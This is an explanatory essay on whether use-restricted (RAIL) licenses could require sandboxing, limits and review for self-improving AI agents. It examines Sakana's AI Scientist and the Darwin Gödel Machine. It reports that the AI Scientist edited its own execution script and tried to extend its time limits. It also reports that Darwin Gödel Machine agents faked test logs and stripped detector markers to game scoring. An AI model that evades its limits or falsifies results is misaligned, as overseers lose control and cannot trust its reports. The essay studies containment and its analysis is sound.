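# Use-restricted licenses and self-improving AI agent code

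## How use-restricted licenses and self-improving agents work

A use-restricted license is a public license that lets anyone copy and modify software or an AI model but forbids certain listed uses. The best-known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which a volunteer group called the RAIL Initiative has promoted since 2019. Developers attach these licenses mostly to AI models and sometimes to source code. Researchers have also built AI agents that edit their own source code and keep the edits that raise their scores, and some publish that code for others to run. A developer who publishes such an agent might hope to use the license to forbid careless experiments with it. Whether that could work depends partly on copyright and partly on which parts of the agent a license can cover.

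### Why published code needs a license

Being able to read code on a public website does not by itself give someone the right to use it, though many people assume it does. Under section 106 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, only the copyright owner may reproduce a work, distribute copies to the public, or prepare "derivative works", which are new works that adapt or build on the original. A license is permission from the owner (the licensor) for someone else (the licensee) to do these things, on terms the owner sets.

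If a developer posts code without a license, nobody else may reproduce, distribute or adapt it, according to *Licensing a repository* by the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub's terms of service do let other users view a public repository and fork it, which means making a separately maintained copy. But being able to view and fork code does not give anyone permission to use it, according to *No License* on GitHub's advice site Choose a License. If the owner later makes the repository private, forks that other people have already made remain in place.

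Section 106 gives the owner no exclusive right over *using* a program, although running a program involves copying it into a computer's memory, which blurs the distinction. A licensor who wants to restrict use must either make the restrictions a condition of the permission to copy and modify, or rely on the user's promise as a contract. Courts treat these two approaches differently. Copyright also protects an author's expression of an idea, not the idea itself. According to the House committee report that accompanies section 106, a derivative work infringes only if it incorporates some portion of the original. A programmer who reads a paper describing an agent and writes a new one from scratch therefore doesn't need a license.

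### Permissive, copyleft and use-restricted licenses

Public licenses impose different conditions. The standard permissive example is *The MIT License*, published by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open-source licenses. It lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction", so long as they keep the copyright notice.

Copyleft licenses, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who passes a program on, changed or unchanged, to pass on the same terms. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that without this requirement, a middleman could change the program and sell the result as a proprietary product, removing the freedom that the author meant everyone to have. Authors can impose the requirement only because they keep the copyright.

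Use-restricted licenses apply this mechanism of inherited terms to limits on behavior. The RAIL Initiative compares them to copyleft in its *FAQ*, but acknowledges that they are not open-source licenses because the Open Source Definition (the Open Source Initiative's ten criteria) rules out limits on fields of use.

| Kind of license | Example | Copying and modifying | Terms for passing it on | Limits on use |
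|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Keep the notices | None |
| Copyleft | GPL | Allowed | Same license for modified versions | None |
| Use-restricted | OpenRAIL | Allowed | Own terms, if they repeat the use restrictions | Listed uses forbidden |

### The parts of a RAIL

The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that forbids certain uses and requires everyone downstream to pass on at least the same prohibitions. The RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2022) is a short example.

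After some definitions, it sets out the grant, in which each contributor gives the user a worldwide, royalty-free right to reproduce the code, prepare derivative works and distribute the results. These are the rights that section 106 reserves to the owner. Other RAILs word the grant differently. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the BLOOM language model, made the grant in its model license perpetual and irrevocable. The software project ccBT (2025), which produced its license with an online RAIL generator, grants rights "conditioned upon compliance" with the section on permitted use. That phrase could matter in court, because whether a term is a condition or a promise affects which remedies a licensor gets.

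The behavioral-use clauses come next. They list what the user agrees not to do with the code or anything derived from it. The source code license groups them under surveillance, computer-generated media, health care and crime. For example, a user may not use the code to infer someone's religion, make realistic fake video without a label, set an insurance premium, or predict whether a person will commit a crime. BigScience's list has thirteen items and is broader, starting with any violation of law. Nearly all of these clauses concern end uses that affect other people. The source code license comes closest to regulating *how* somebody runs the software in its ban on diagnosing medical conditions without human oversight. It has no clause on autonomous operation or self-modifying code.

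Licensors can write their own list, though, and the RAIL Initiative does not claim that the standard lists cover every harm. The generator offers ten mandatory and fifteen optional clauses, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). The engineering standards body IEEE (2025) has since published a standard for such licenses that also separates required from additional clauses.

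The flow-down clause is meant to stop users from passing the code to others free of the use restrictions. Anyone who distributes the code must include the full license, write the use restrictions into any further agreement as an enforceable term, and require their own users to comply. In an example from the RAIL Initiative's FAQ, a company that adapts an OpenRAIL model into a commercial chatbot may sell the chatbot under its own license, but that license must include the same restrictions.

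If the software is put to a forbidden use, the source code license allows the licensor to end the license, disable the software (if need be through instructions built into it beforehand), demand the return or destruction of all copies, and post a notice of the violation for a year. The license is poorly drafted in places. As written, the notice would state that the *licensor* had violated the license, presumably a slip for "licensee", and the flow-down clause applies to "the Work", a term missing from the definitions.

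BigScience's license has no general termination clause. It lets the licensor restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", but this is hard to do once the model's files are on someone else's computer. The RAIL Initiative advises licensors to write to the offender first, then ask the hosting platform to take the material down, and go to court only in exceptional cases.

### What the name endings mean

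The letters at the end of a RAIL's name show which parts of an AI system it restricts: D for data, A for an application or service, M for a model, and S for source code. Combined letters go in that order, so a RAIL-MS restricts a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that licensees may redistribute it, and anything they derive from it, under terms they choose, as long as those terms keep the use restrictions. ccBT's license is a RAIL-AMS without the prefix because its users may not distribute the software or make derivatives.

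These letters show which parts of a system a license restricts. The original BLOOM license restricts the model but leaves the underlying source code under its ordinary open-source terms. BigScience's later OpenRAIL-M, a general version of the same license, exempts accompanying code from its flow-down clause. An M license on an agent's language model would therefore do little to restrict the agent's own code. A developer who wants to restrict that code needs an S license. The RAIL Initiative offers its source code license as a sample OpenRAIL-S and advises developers to reference it in every file and preferably at every function. Some developers do want to restrict code. McDuff and colleagues found that nearly half of 308 licenses from the generator restricted source code, although behavioral-use clauses had traditionally covered models and end uses.

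### The case for restricting use

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), first posted in November 2020, makes the fullest early argument for these licenses. Contractor and colleagues point out that journals and conferences expect researchers to publish code and models, yet similar image-recognition designs can be used to look for cancer in a mammogram or identify faces in a crowd. Developers could hold their work back, as OpenAI did when it released only a much smaller version of its GPT-2 model. Contractor and colleagues saw a license as a less extreme option that would let developers share their work but forbid the uses that worried them.

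Part of the paper's argument is that developers know where their own systems fail and can write that knowledge into the license terms. These terms can address the flaws of a single model, which no legislature is going to pass a law about. The paper works through fact sheets that IBM had published for several small models. A weather forecaster trained on data from the northeastern United States did badly elsewhere, so the paper offers a clause forbidding forecasts for anywhere else. An image captioner always produced a caption, even for objects absent from its training data, so the example clause forbids using it as an aid for visually impaired people.

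Legislatures are slow, too. Contractor and colleagues point out that the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December 2020 over acquisitions made in 2012 and 2014. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) later restated the point in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. They think government regulation is the better tool in the long term, but that it leaves a gap while the technology changes every month. They also think some developers will want restrictions where they find regulation too weak.

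The argument's main strength is that a licensor can sue for breach of contract or infringement. Companies and institutes had already published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but compliance with them was voluntary. Contractor and colleagues also expect licenses to work without lawsuits, because corporate lawyers check the terms of the software their companies adopt and would rather avoid a forbidden use than litigate over it. The researchers hope such restrictions will eventually become a norm among developers.

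The paper acknowledges that these licenses have weak points. A licensor has to discover a violation before acting on it, and the paper imagines an independent developer with a GitHub repository trying to hold a large corporation to the license terms. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still called the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Automated scanners can find licensed code, but they are much worse at detecting how it is used. The case for these licenses relies on a prediction about how users, corporate lawyers and judges will behave, so its strength depends on what they did once real projects carried such terms.

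### Self-improving agents: scaffold and model

An AI agent is a language model, which takes in and produces text, with ordinary program code around it. This code, called the scaffold or harness, supplies instructions, memory, tools such as a command line, and a loop that feeds results back to the model until it finishes the task. A self-improving agent changes its own model or scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that retrain the model from systems that rewrite the scaffold, and describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. It describes the field's aim as improvement with little or no human input.

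*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. In the paper's experiments, Σ is a source-code repository and θ never changes. In the usual self-improvement loop, the agent reads its own repository, proposes a change and writes it into a copy of itself. The copy then attempts a set of test tasks. If it does well, the system keeps it as a starting point for further changes, so (θ, Σ₀) leads to (θ, Σ₁), and so on.

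*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces a short lineage of self-improving agents. SICA showed that a coding agent could improve its benchmark results by editing its own codebase with basic file tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine added an archive of earlier versions that new versions can branch from. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how promising a version is from the performance of its descendants.

Ren and colleagues tested self-improvement methods on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering test, starting with an agent that scored 60.0%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's method raised the score to 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's raised it to 88.3%. The researchers' own system, ELITE, reached 85.6% without trying its new versions on any test tasks along the way. ELITE drafts several changes separately, reads the resulting code and merges the compatible changes. It accepts the merged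 version only after automatic checks that the program works and that the edits stay within their permitted scope. Performance collapsed when they removed the validity filter, so at least some constraints on self-modification also improve the agent.

People still set many of the conditions under which agents modify themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current self-modification experiments use a fixed set of tasks and fixed rules for scoring versions and choosing which to build on, and that the process becomes harder to control as the loops become more open-ended. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns researchers not to treat frozen model parameters as sufficient evidence that improvement will level off, because a changing scaffold can widen the range of programs the same model can build.

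A source code license covers the scaffold Σ, but the model often comes under other terms, because many agents call a commercial model over the internet and the provider's user agreement governs that service. A provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, which Contractor and colleagues considered much easier than suing. The scaffold's author cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded the code. If the experimenter pairs the scaffold with a downloadable model under a permissive license, no provider can cut off access, and only the scaffold's license restricts use.

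A self-improving agent gives a copyright owner more grounds for a claim than an ordinary program does. Each round of the loop copies and modifies the scaffold, and section 106 lists both acts among the owner's exclusive rights, but not merely running a program. The use restrictions should therefore apply to every generation, at least while some of the original code survives. Enough rewriting might remove all of that code, and the agent could delete the license notices along the way.

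From here on, an "unsafe" experiment is one that runs such a loop without isolation, limits or human review, whatever the agent is for. Isolation means a sandbox that separates the agent from other machines and the open internet. Limits cap its running time, spending and permissions. Human review means a person examines the agent's changes to itself before they take effect.

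## The AI Scientist: a research agent under a Responsible AI License

The AI Scientist is an agent that carries out machine-learning research, from choosing an idea to writing the paper, and writes and runs its own programs to do so. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released the agent's code in August 2024 and now publishes it under The AI Scientist Source Code License, which the repository's README describes as a derivative of the Responsible AI License (RAIL). During Sakana's tests, the agent edited some of its programs in ways nobody had intended, so the license terms can be assessed against a real incident.

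### What the agent does

The original version starts from a user-supplied template containing a working experiment (for example, a script that trains a small language model), a plotting script and a few seed ideas. A language model proposes further ideas and searches the literature to check that they are new. It then edits the experiment script, runs it, plots the results and writes a paper, which another part of the system reviews. The second version, AI Scientist-v2, needs no template. The software developer Hoang Yell writes in *AI Scientist-v2* that the system starts several approaches to a topic, modifies and runs the code for each, and puts more effort into those that score best.

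*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, by Lu, Lu and colleagues, described the whole project in *Nature* in March 2026. With the organizers' permission, the team had submitted three unedited AI-written manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 papers might be AI-generated but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Sakana AI reported that the average, 6.33, was above the acceptance threshold and higher than 55% of the human-written papers received. The team then withdrew the manuscript, as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it was an easier test than the main conference would have been.

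Outsiders found the original version much less impressive. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers. But each paper cost only $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work. GPT-4o is now old, and Sakana AI has since found that better underlying models produce better papers, as judged by its automated reviewer.

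The AI Scientist normally edits the experiment and not its own scaffold, so it is not quite a self-improving agent in the sense used here. This weakens Sakana's position as copyright owner, because it may own none of the edited code. Beel and colleagues wrote their own experiment, a film recommender, so the agent was rewriting their code. They still needed Sakana's permission to copy the scaffold onto their computers, but not for each round of edits. If they had used one of Sakana's templates, the edited script would have derived partly from Sakana's release and partly from the outside repositories Sakana had drawn on.

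### The license and its template

The README requires users to disclose the use of AI in any scientific manuscript they produce with the code, a requirement that is not in the RAIL source code license. Hoang Yell reports that version 2 has the same custom license and disclosure requirement.

The word "derivative" doesn't specify how much of the original Sakana kept, so the RAIL Initiative's template is only a guide to Sakana's terms. The RAIL Initiative offers its licenses as samples that developers may adapt, though it recommends consulting a legal expert before changing the use restrictions. One software project, for example, kept most of the RAIL Initiative's wording but replaced the whole list of prohibited uses with a reference to its own terms-of-use file. It also extended the public notice of a violation from one year to ten.

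| Part of the template | What it provides | Bearing on an unsafe experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of rights | Permission to copy, adapt and distribute the code | Covers installing the agent and changing its scaffold |
| Prohibited uses | Bans in surveillance, generated media, health care and crime | None concerns self-modification or running without a sandbox |
| Flow-down | Distributors must bind their users to those bans | Passes on the listed bans and nothing else |
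| Termination | The licensor may end the license, disable the software and demand all copies | Available only after a prohibited use |
| Disclaimers | The software comes "as is" and the user assumes the risks | Protects the licensor, not third parties |

The template has two versions, and the obligations of anyone who distributes Sakana's code would depend on which one Sakana adapted. The RAIL Initiative's original text of February 2019 required distributors only to include a copy of the license. Version 1.1, released in November 2022, added the flow-down clause, but that clause refers only to the section listing prohibited uses. If Sakana left the clause unchanged and put its disclosure duty in another section, a company that built a product on the AI Scientist would have to include the ban on crime prediction in its customer contracts, but not the duty to disclose AI authorship.

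The source code template prohibited the same uses in 2022 as in 2019, since the list did not change between the two versions. In its FAQ for the first version, the RAIL Initiative had called the four areas on the list a first step and promised to expand the scope over time. It later produced other licenses with different lists.

### Would any clause have covered Sakana's own incident?

Sakana AI disclosed in its August 2024 announcement that the agent sometimes modified and launched its own execution script to increase its chance of success. Edwards (2024) reported in the Ars Technica article *Research AI system attempts to modify experiment code to extend runtime* that one such run left the script endlessly calling itself. The agent also tried to change the time limits the researchers had placed on it. Although these edits were to experiment code rather than to the scaffold, isolation and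 limits exist to contain this kind of behavior.

Sakana responded with advice in the README, where it warns that the code will execute programs written by a language model and that these programs might use dangerous packages, access the web or start other processes. It tells users to run the code at their own discretion and asks them to "containerize and restrict web access appropriately". The repository includes a container, a form of sandbox, which a volunteer contributed, but the sample command for starting it does not restrict network access. Most users couldn't cut off the network entirely, because the agent has to reach a commercial language model over the internet.

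If an outside user's script kept relaunching itself, no clause in the RAIL template would apply, because the template restricts uses such as inferring someone's religion or setting insurance premiums. The licensor could not terminate the license either, since termination requires a prohibited use. The user would still be in compliance after deliberately removing the time limits and running the code without a container and with open internet access. Sakana's own license has the same gap unless it includes a clause that the README does not mention. Early copies of the README already contained the warning about containers before Sakana adopted its custom license, which made disclosure a legal duty but left containment as advice.

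The template would prohibit some harmless research. Its surveillance clause forbids using the code to infer personal characteristics such as age, gender or health. Beel and colleagues tested the agent on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings that also records users' ages and genders. An agent asked to improve film recommendations might well try to predict a user's age from the ratings, which the clause forbids. The person running the agent might not find out until they read the finished paper.

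It is unclear whether that person would have broken the license. The template forbids certain uses "by You or any third party subject to Your control", and defines "You" as an individual or legal entity, which an AI agent is not. A licensor would argue that anything the program does during a run counts as the operator's use. The operator could reply that using software *to* infer someone's age implies intent. The termination clause is broader because it takes effect "upon the occurrence" of a restricted use, regardless of intent. Licensors wrote these terms for tools that do what their users choose, so they are hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own experiments.

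### The power to disable the software

The template's most drastic term lets the licensor disable the software after a prohibited use. The licensor may include the disabling instructions from the start or install them later, and may take possession of all copies "wherever located, without demand or notice". On paper, this is the license's strongest safety mechanism, and it seems to give the licensor a way to shut down an agent.

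In practice, the licensor would struggle to disable The AI Scientist remotely. The user installs it as Python files on a Linux machine, and the setup instructions involve no connection to Sakana's servers. A built-in kill switch would sit in readable code, and the license template lets users modify that code without forbidding them to remove the switch. An agent with permission to edit its own scaffold could also remove it, perhaps by accident. Installing a switch later would require access to the user's computer. A licensor that broke into the computer to do this would be relying on a clause in a public license as a defense to hacking, and few companies would take that risk.

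A model provider can still cut off a user who relies on its service, but users of the AI Scientist can avoid this by running a model on their own machines. An early copy of the README, in Hugging Face's *The AI Scientist*, includes a command for running the agent with Mistral NeMo through Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models locally.

The template also has gentler remedies. The licensor may post the public notice and notify everyone affected by the use of the software. If Sakana's license extends these remedies to a breach of the disclosure duty, Sakana could write to the journal or conference that had accepted an undeclared AI paper. That would probably work better than any kill switch, although anyone could do it without a license clause.

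### The duty to disclose AI authorship

Sakana AI has clear reasons to want disclosure. In its post about the *Nature* paper, it warned that automated paper-writing could overwhelm peer review and inflate researchers' credentials. The template has one similar rule, which permits realistic synthetic audio and video of people and events as long as they have a caption, watermark or other label. That rule does not cover text, so a developer worried about undeclared AI papers has to write a new rule.

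The new disclosure duty is less closely tied to copyright than the rest of the license. A finished manuscript is usually neither a copy nor an adaptation of the program that produced it, just as a novel is not an adaptation of the word processor. Sakana can still make disclosure a term of the license, but depending on the wording, a user who doesn't disclose may have broken a promise without losing permission to use the code.

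Breaches are even harder to find. Sakana watermarks the papers it generates and recommends that others do the same, but a user with the source code can remove the watermark. Close reading is not a dependable test either. Reviewers at the ICLR workshop scored one AI paper above the threshold even though they knew that such papers might be among the submissions. Beel and colleagues thought that, even in early 2025, a reviewer who assessed the agent's papers only superficially might struggle to tell them from human work. They also noticed obvious errors, such as repeated sections and a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here", but better models have presumably made these rarer.

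In its post, Sakana describes its own disclosure practices and asks the scientific community to establish norms for AI-generated research, but mentions no action against a user who failed to disclose. Journals and conferences seem more likely than Sakana to enforce disclosure, because they can reject or retract a paper without proving that its author copied anyone's code. For them, the license is useful mainly as a public statement of what authors should do.

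Disclosure also does not make a run safer. A researcher could run the agent on an unprotected network and still comply with the duty by declaring the agent's authorship in the abstract. Keeping the agent in a sandbox would not prevent a breach if the researcher forgot the declaration.

### From Apache 2.0 to a use-restricted license

The AI Scientist was originally released under Apache 2.0, a permissive license, according to press coverage from August 2024. Beel and colleagues were still calling the agent open source in February 2025. Someone outside Sakana later republished the code as a package named ai4s, whose README has no license section. The package was last updated on July 1, 2025, according to *ai4s*, a page by the software-security company Socket. A copy on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, had the new notice by April 2026. Sakana therefore probably added the notice between July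 2025 and April 2026, though it could have done so somewhat earlier if whoever made the package copied an old README.

People who already had the code kept their Apache 2.0 terms when Sakana changed the license file. The Apache license grants each recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission, so Sakana can offer its next version on different terms but cannot withdraw the permission it gave with the last one. Recipients may also pass the old version on under Apache 2.0, so a newcomer can still get it lawfully from someone else's fork. Git, the system that stores the project's history, normally keeps earlier versions, each with the license file it had at the time. A fork that merges Sakana's newer code takes on the newer terms for that code.

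The same rules make relicensing easy for the developer. Volunteers had contributed at least seven templates to the project, on subjects from earthquake prediction to infectious disease. If they did so under Apache 2.0, Sakana did not need their agreement to the new license, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone put different terms on a modified work as a whole, provided they keep the required notices. The volunteers' original templates stay available under the old terms.

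Many people had copies of the code by then. Beel and colleagues counted over 1,300 forks in early February 2025, and an unofficial mirror of Sakana AI's GitHub page showed about 1,800 in March 2026. If few owners deleted their forks, roughly seven in ten of the 1,800 date from before February 2025, when no known copy of the README had the restrictive notice. Fork counts understate the number of copies, because anyone can download the code without forking it.

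These old copies can also stay useful as they age. According to the README, a user can connect a new language model by editing a single file. Since better models produce better papers, an Apache-licensed copy from 2024 can keep improving without Sakana's later work on the scaffold. A developer who wants a use restriction to matter would have to include it in the first release, because a restriction added after the agent becomes popular binds mainly the people who want the newest version.

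People who take the newer code may not notice the restrictions either. Gitee's license field for its copy reads "Not specified", even though the README on the same page states the license. SourceForge's *The AI Scientist-v2*, a mirror of the second version, labels it "MIT License", which contradicts Hoang Yell's account of the custom terms. A 2026 catalogue entry, *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)*, more accurately lists the license as "Other", notes that the Open Source Initiative has not approved it, and warns readers to verify the terms before reusing the code. A wrong label on a mirror does not give anyone rights that Sakana withheld, but a user who relies on it could break the license in good faith, and software that checks licenses by reading such labels would not flag the restrictions.

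The RAIL Initiative advises putting a license reference in every file, and preferably at every function, to prevent this. The advice has an unusual drawback when an agent reads the code. In the early README on Hugging Face, Sakana's developers said they would normally credit other people's code inside the template files, but had moved the credits to the README because the agent would see them and it was "unclear how this would affect The AI Scientist". A license notice in every file would also become part of what the agent reads while it works. The notice might do no harm, but the developers had a practical reason to keep legal text out of the code.

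Sakana releases some of its work without use restrictions. According to the mirror of Sakana AI's GitHub page, ShinkaEvolve, its system for evolving computer programs, was under Apache 2.0 in March 2026, as were several of its benchmarks and datasets. ShinkaEvolve has a language model write variations on a program, tests them, and builds on those that score well. This is closer to the self-improvement loop than anything the AI Scientist does, and someone could use it to improve an agent's scaffold. The Apache license has no rule about how to run the software, so users may run ShinkaEvolve without a sandbox. Sakana put its restrictive license on the agent that writes papers, which is more consistent with a worry about undeclared AI authorship than with one about runaway code.

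## The Darwin Gödel Machine: what a clause against unsafe self-improvement would have to say

Unlike the AI Scientist, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) rewrites its own scaffold. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI published it in May 2025 and released the code, so anyone can run the kind of loop that a clause against unsafe self-improvement would have to describe.

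The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s. The Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so the DGM makes a change first and then tests it.

### How the agent rewrites itself

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with an archive containing one simple agent, which has a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. At each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive. It favors agents that score well and have few working children, but every agent has some chance of being picked.

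The parent agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its code. The new version (the child) attempts 10 tasks to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a test of 200 tasks. The system adds a child to the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent, and discards the others.

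Keeping the weaker versions helped. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, a single bad edit made later progress harder. When they also tried having the original agent make every edit, the early gains soon tapered off.

The agent cannot edit the DGM code that maintains the archive and chooses parents, or the handwritten procedure that turns test logs into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up involving researchers at Meta, lets the agent rewrite that procedure.

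### Results in 2025 and since

Over 80 iterations, the DGM's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have confirmed are solvable. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the scores are now out of date.

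The improvements to the scaffold still helped after that model was replaced. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Someone who copies an evolved agent can therefore keep upgrading the model inside it, as can someone with an old copy of the AI Scientist.

Other researchers soon built on the code. The README of the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (HGM) acknowledges that its code is based on the DGM's. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, had noticed that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Their system instead judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

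estimated promise = tests passed in the clade ÷ tests attempted in the clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 20 each. The clade has passed 70 of 180, or 39%. Agent B passes 24, but its children pass 33 and 36, so its clade has passed 93 of 180, or 52%. The DGM would favor A because it uses the parents' own scores, whereas HGM would favor B because it uses the clades' scores. HGM also decides separately when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one, so it can stop testing a version that keeps failing.

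HGM scored 56.67% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 53.33% for the DGM, and used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. Later systems have scored much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a score of 78.3% on the same 60 tasks, which the *Mendel Gödel Machine* achieved with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba releases many of these models for download under open-source terms, so no provider could cut off a user who runs one locally.

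### Safeguards in the experiment and in the release

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with limited network access and put a strict time limit on each execution. They monitored scores and code changes, and the archive recorded which version came from which. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run, and later treated the log as genuine. The researchers then asked the DGM to reduce this behavior and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's output. Some versions removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and so got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers caught this by looking through the recorded changes.

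That review happened after the fact. Zhang and colleagues do not describe anyone approving each change before the next version ran, and requiring such approval would defeat much of the purpose of a two-week automated search. A clause requiring advance approval of every self-modification would therefore have forbidden the DGM experiment, even though it ran in a sandbox.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* discourages running agents without a sandbox, and the setup instructions in its repository have users check that Docker, a program for running software in containers, is working. The README warns that the repository executes untrusted code written by a model, which "may still behave destructively", and says that anyone using the repository accepts the risks. Like the AI Scientist's README, it leaves containment to the user.

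The license probably also lets users run the loop however they like. Zhang and colleagues describe all their code as open source, and an unmodified fork of the repository includes a license file. If that description is accurate, the license can't restrict what the code is used for, because the Open Source Definition doesn't allow limits on fields of use. About 2,200 GitHub users have starred the repository, so many people have already had the chance to copy the code if a restriction is added now.

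The warning has spread without any flow-down clause. The READMEs of HGM and HyperAgents (the code for the Meta follow-up) both repeat it word for word. Developers are evidently willing to copy a paragraph that imposes no obligations, but it is less clear whether they would have copied a binding restriction as readily.

### What existing licenses cover

None of the 25 clauses in the RAIL license generator mentions self-modification, sandboxes or limits on an agent's resources, though five come close enough to be worth checking. The full list, in the 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues, covers discrimination, disinformation, legal rights, privacy, health, military use and a few other subjects.

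| Clause | What it forbids | Why it would not cover an unsafe loop |
|---|---|---|
| 8, mandatory | Interacting autonomously with a person without disclosure and consent | The loop works on code and test tasks |
| 10, mandatory | Fully automated decisions that create, change or end a binding obligation | It might apply if the agent rented a server, but not if it rewrote itself |
| 11, optional | Breaking any applicable law | Running an agent without a sandbox is not usually illegal |
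| 23, optional | Making or spreading malware or other content meant to harm electronic systems | An accident lacks the harmful purpose |
| 24, optional | Deliberately misleading others, including by hiding known dangers from end users | A lone experimenter has no end users |

Clauses 11 and 23 might apply after an agent has broken into another computer, depending on the law and the user's intent. But a clause against unsafe experiments should apply before anything goes wrong.

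Clause 16, one of the health clauses, is a more useful model for drafting. It forbids giving medical advice with an unaccredited system, but makes an exception for internal research with "independent and accountable oversight". The exception allows a risky activity only if the user takes precautions, which is what a developer of self-improving agents would want.

The generator can also produce a license that bans all self-modification, though probably not on purpose. The ccBT license forbids derivatives and counts every modified version as one, so an agent under it could not lawfully edit its own code, even on an isolated machine. The ban results from choosing a plain RAIL over an OpenRAIL, and it also stops everyone else from improving the program by hand.

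No published license seems to forbid unsafe self-improvement specifically. The closest is *NoAiLicense*, an addendum that developers can attach to an ordinary license to forbid using their work for training, fine-tuning or "otherwise improving" any AI system. It seems aimed mainly at companies that train models on other people's code. Read literally, though, it would also forbid an agent from using its own code to improve itself, whether the experiment was careful or reckless.

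The *HyperAgents* repository uses the Creative Commons license CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which forbids commercial use and requires people who share adaptations to use the same terms. This restricts who can run a self-improving agent, but the restriction is unrelated to safety. The license permits a hobbyist to run the loop on an unprotected home network but forbids a company that sells the results from running it, even in a highly secure laboratory.

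### An illustrative clause

The following wording is the author's own illustration and does not come from any existing license.

> You may not use the Software to run a self-modification loop unless:
>
> (a) every version runs in an environment that blocks access to other computers and the internet, except for services You listed before the run began;
>
> (b) controls that the Software cannot change limit its running time, spending and permissions; and
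>
> (c) a person reviews the changes before any modified version runs outside that environment.
>
> A "self-modification loop" is any process in which the Software changes its own code, prompts or tools and runs the changed version without a person first approving the change. "The Software" includes every version derived from it.

The definition does not require the agent to get better. If the clause referred to "self-improvement", a licensee could argue that it didn't cover a version that had scored worse, and the DGM keeps such versions because they can lead to better ones.

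It also does not mention editing files. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes the Gödel Agent, which changes its own program while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its tools mid-task. Neither needs the DGM's separate steps of writing a new version, testing it and storing it in an archive.

The AI Scientist tried to alter its own time limits, so condition (b) requires controls that the agent cannot change. Condition (c) requires human review at the exit from the sandbox, so the clause would have allowed the DGM's original experiment. The drawback is that nobody has to review anything during the run.

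### A university running the loop in a sandbox

A university that repeats the DGM experiment should be able to comply without much trouble. It would have to list the model provider and any sites from which the test tasks download software as permitted services. If a student forgot to list one of those sites, the university would be in breach, even if the omission was harmless. A court or a sensible licensor would probably ignore the breach, but university lawyers may not like relying on that.

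The wording also requires too little of the university. An agent could fake its test logs inside a working sandbox, and the person who later reviewed the changes might trust the logs. The clause could require tests that the agent can neither see nor edit. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a similar approach, in which a system called AIDE² adopts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation. But each such addition would tie the license to one method of testing, and licenses last much longer than methods in this field.

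The university can put an evolved agent online without running it outside the sandbox, so condition (c) would not require anyone to review the agent before it is published. The next user would have to comply with the clause only if the university passed the clause on, so the clause would also need a flow-down term requiring the university to do that.

### A company tuning prompts automatically

Suppose a company uses the agent to fix bugs for its customers. Every night, the agent rewrites its own prompt, tests several versions on old bug reports and adopts the one that did best. It never changes its tools or permissions. The clause still applies because it covers changes to prompts, so the company would have to review every new prompt before using it with customers. That is a heavy requirement for an edit as small as changing "check the code" to "check the code carefully".

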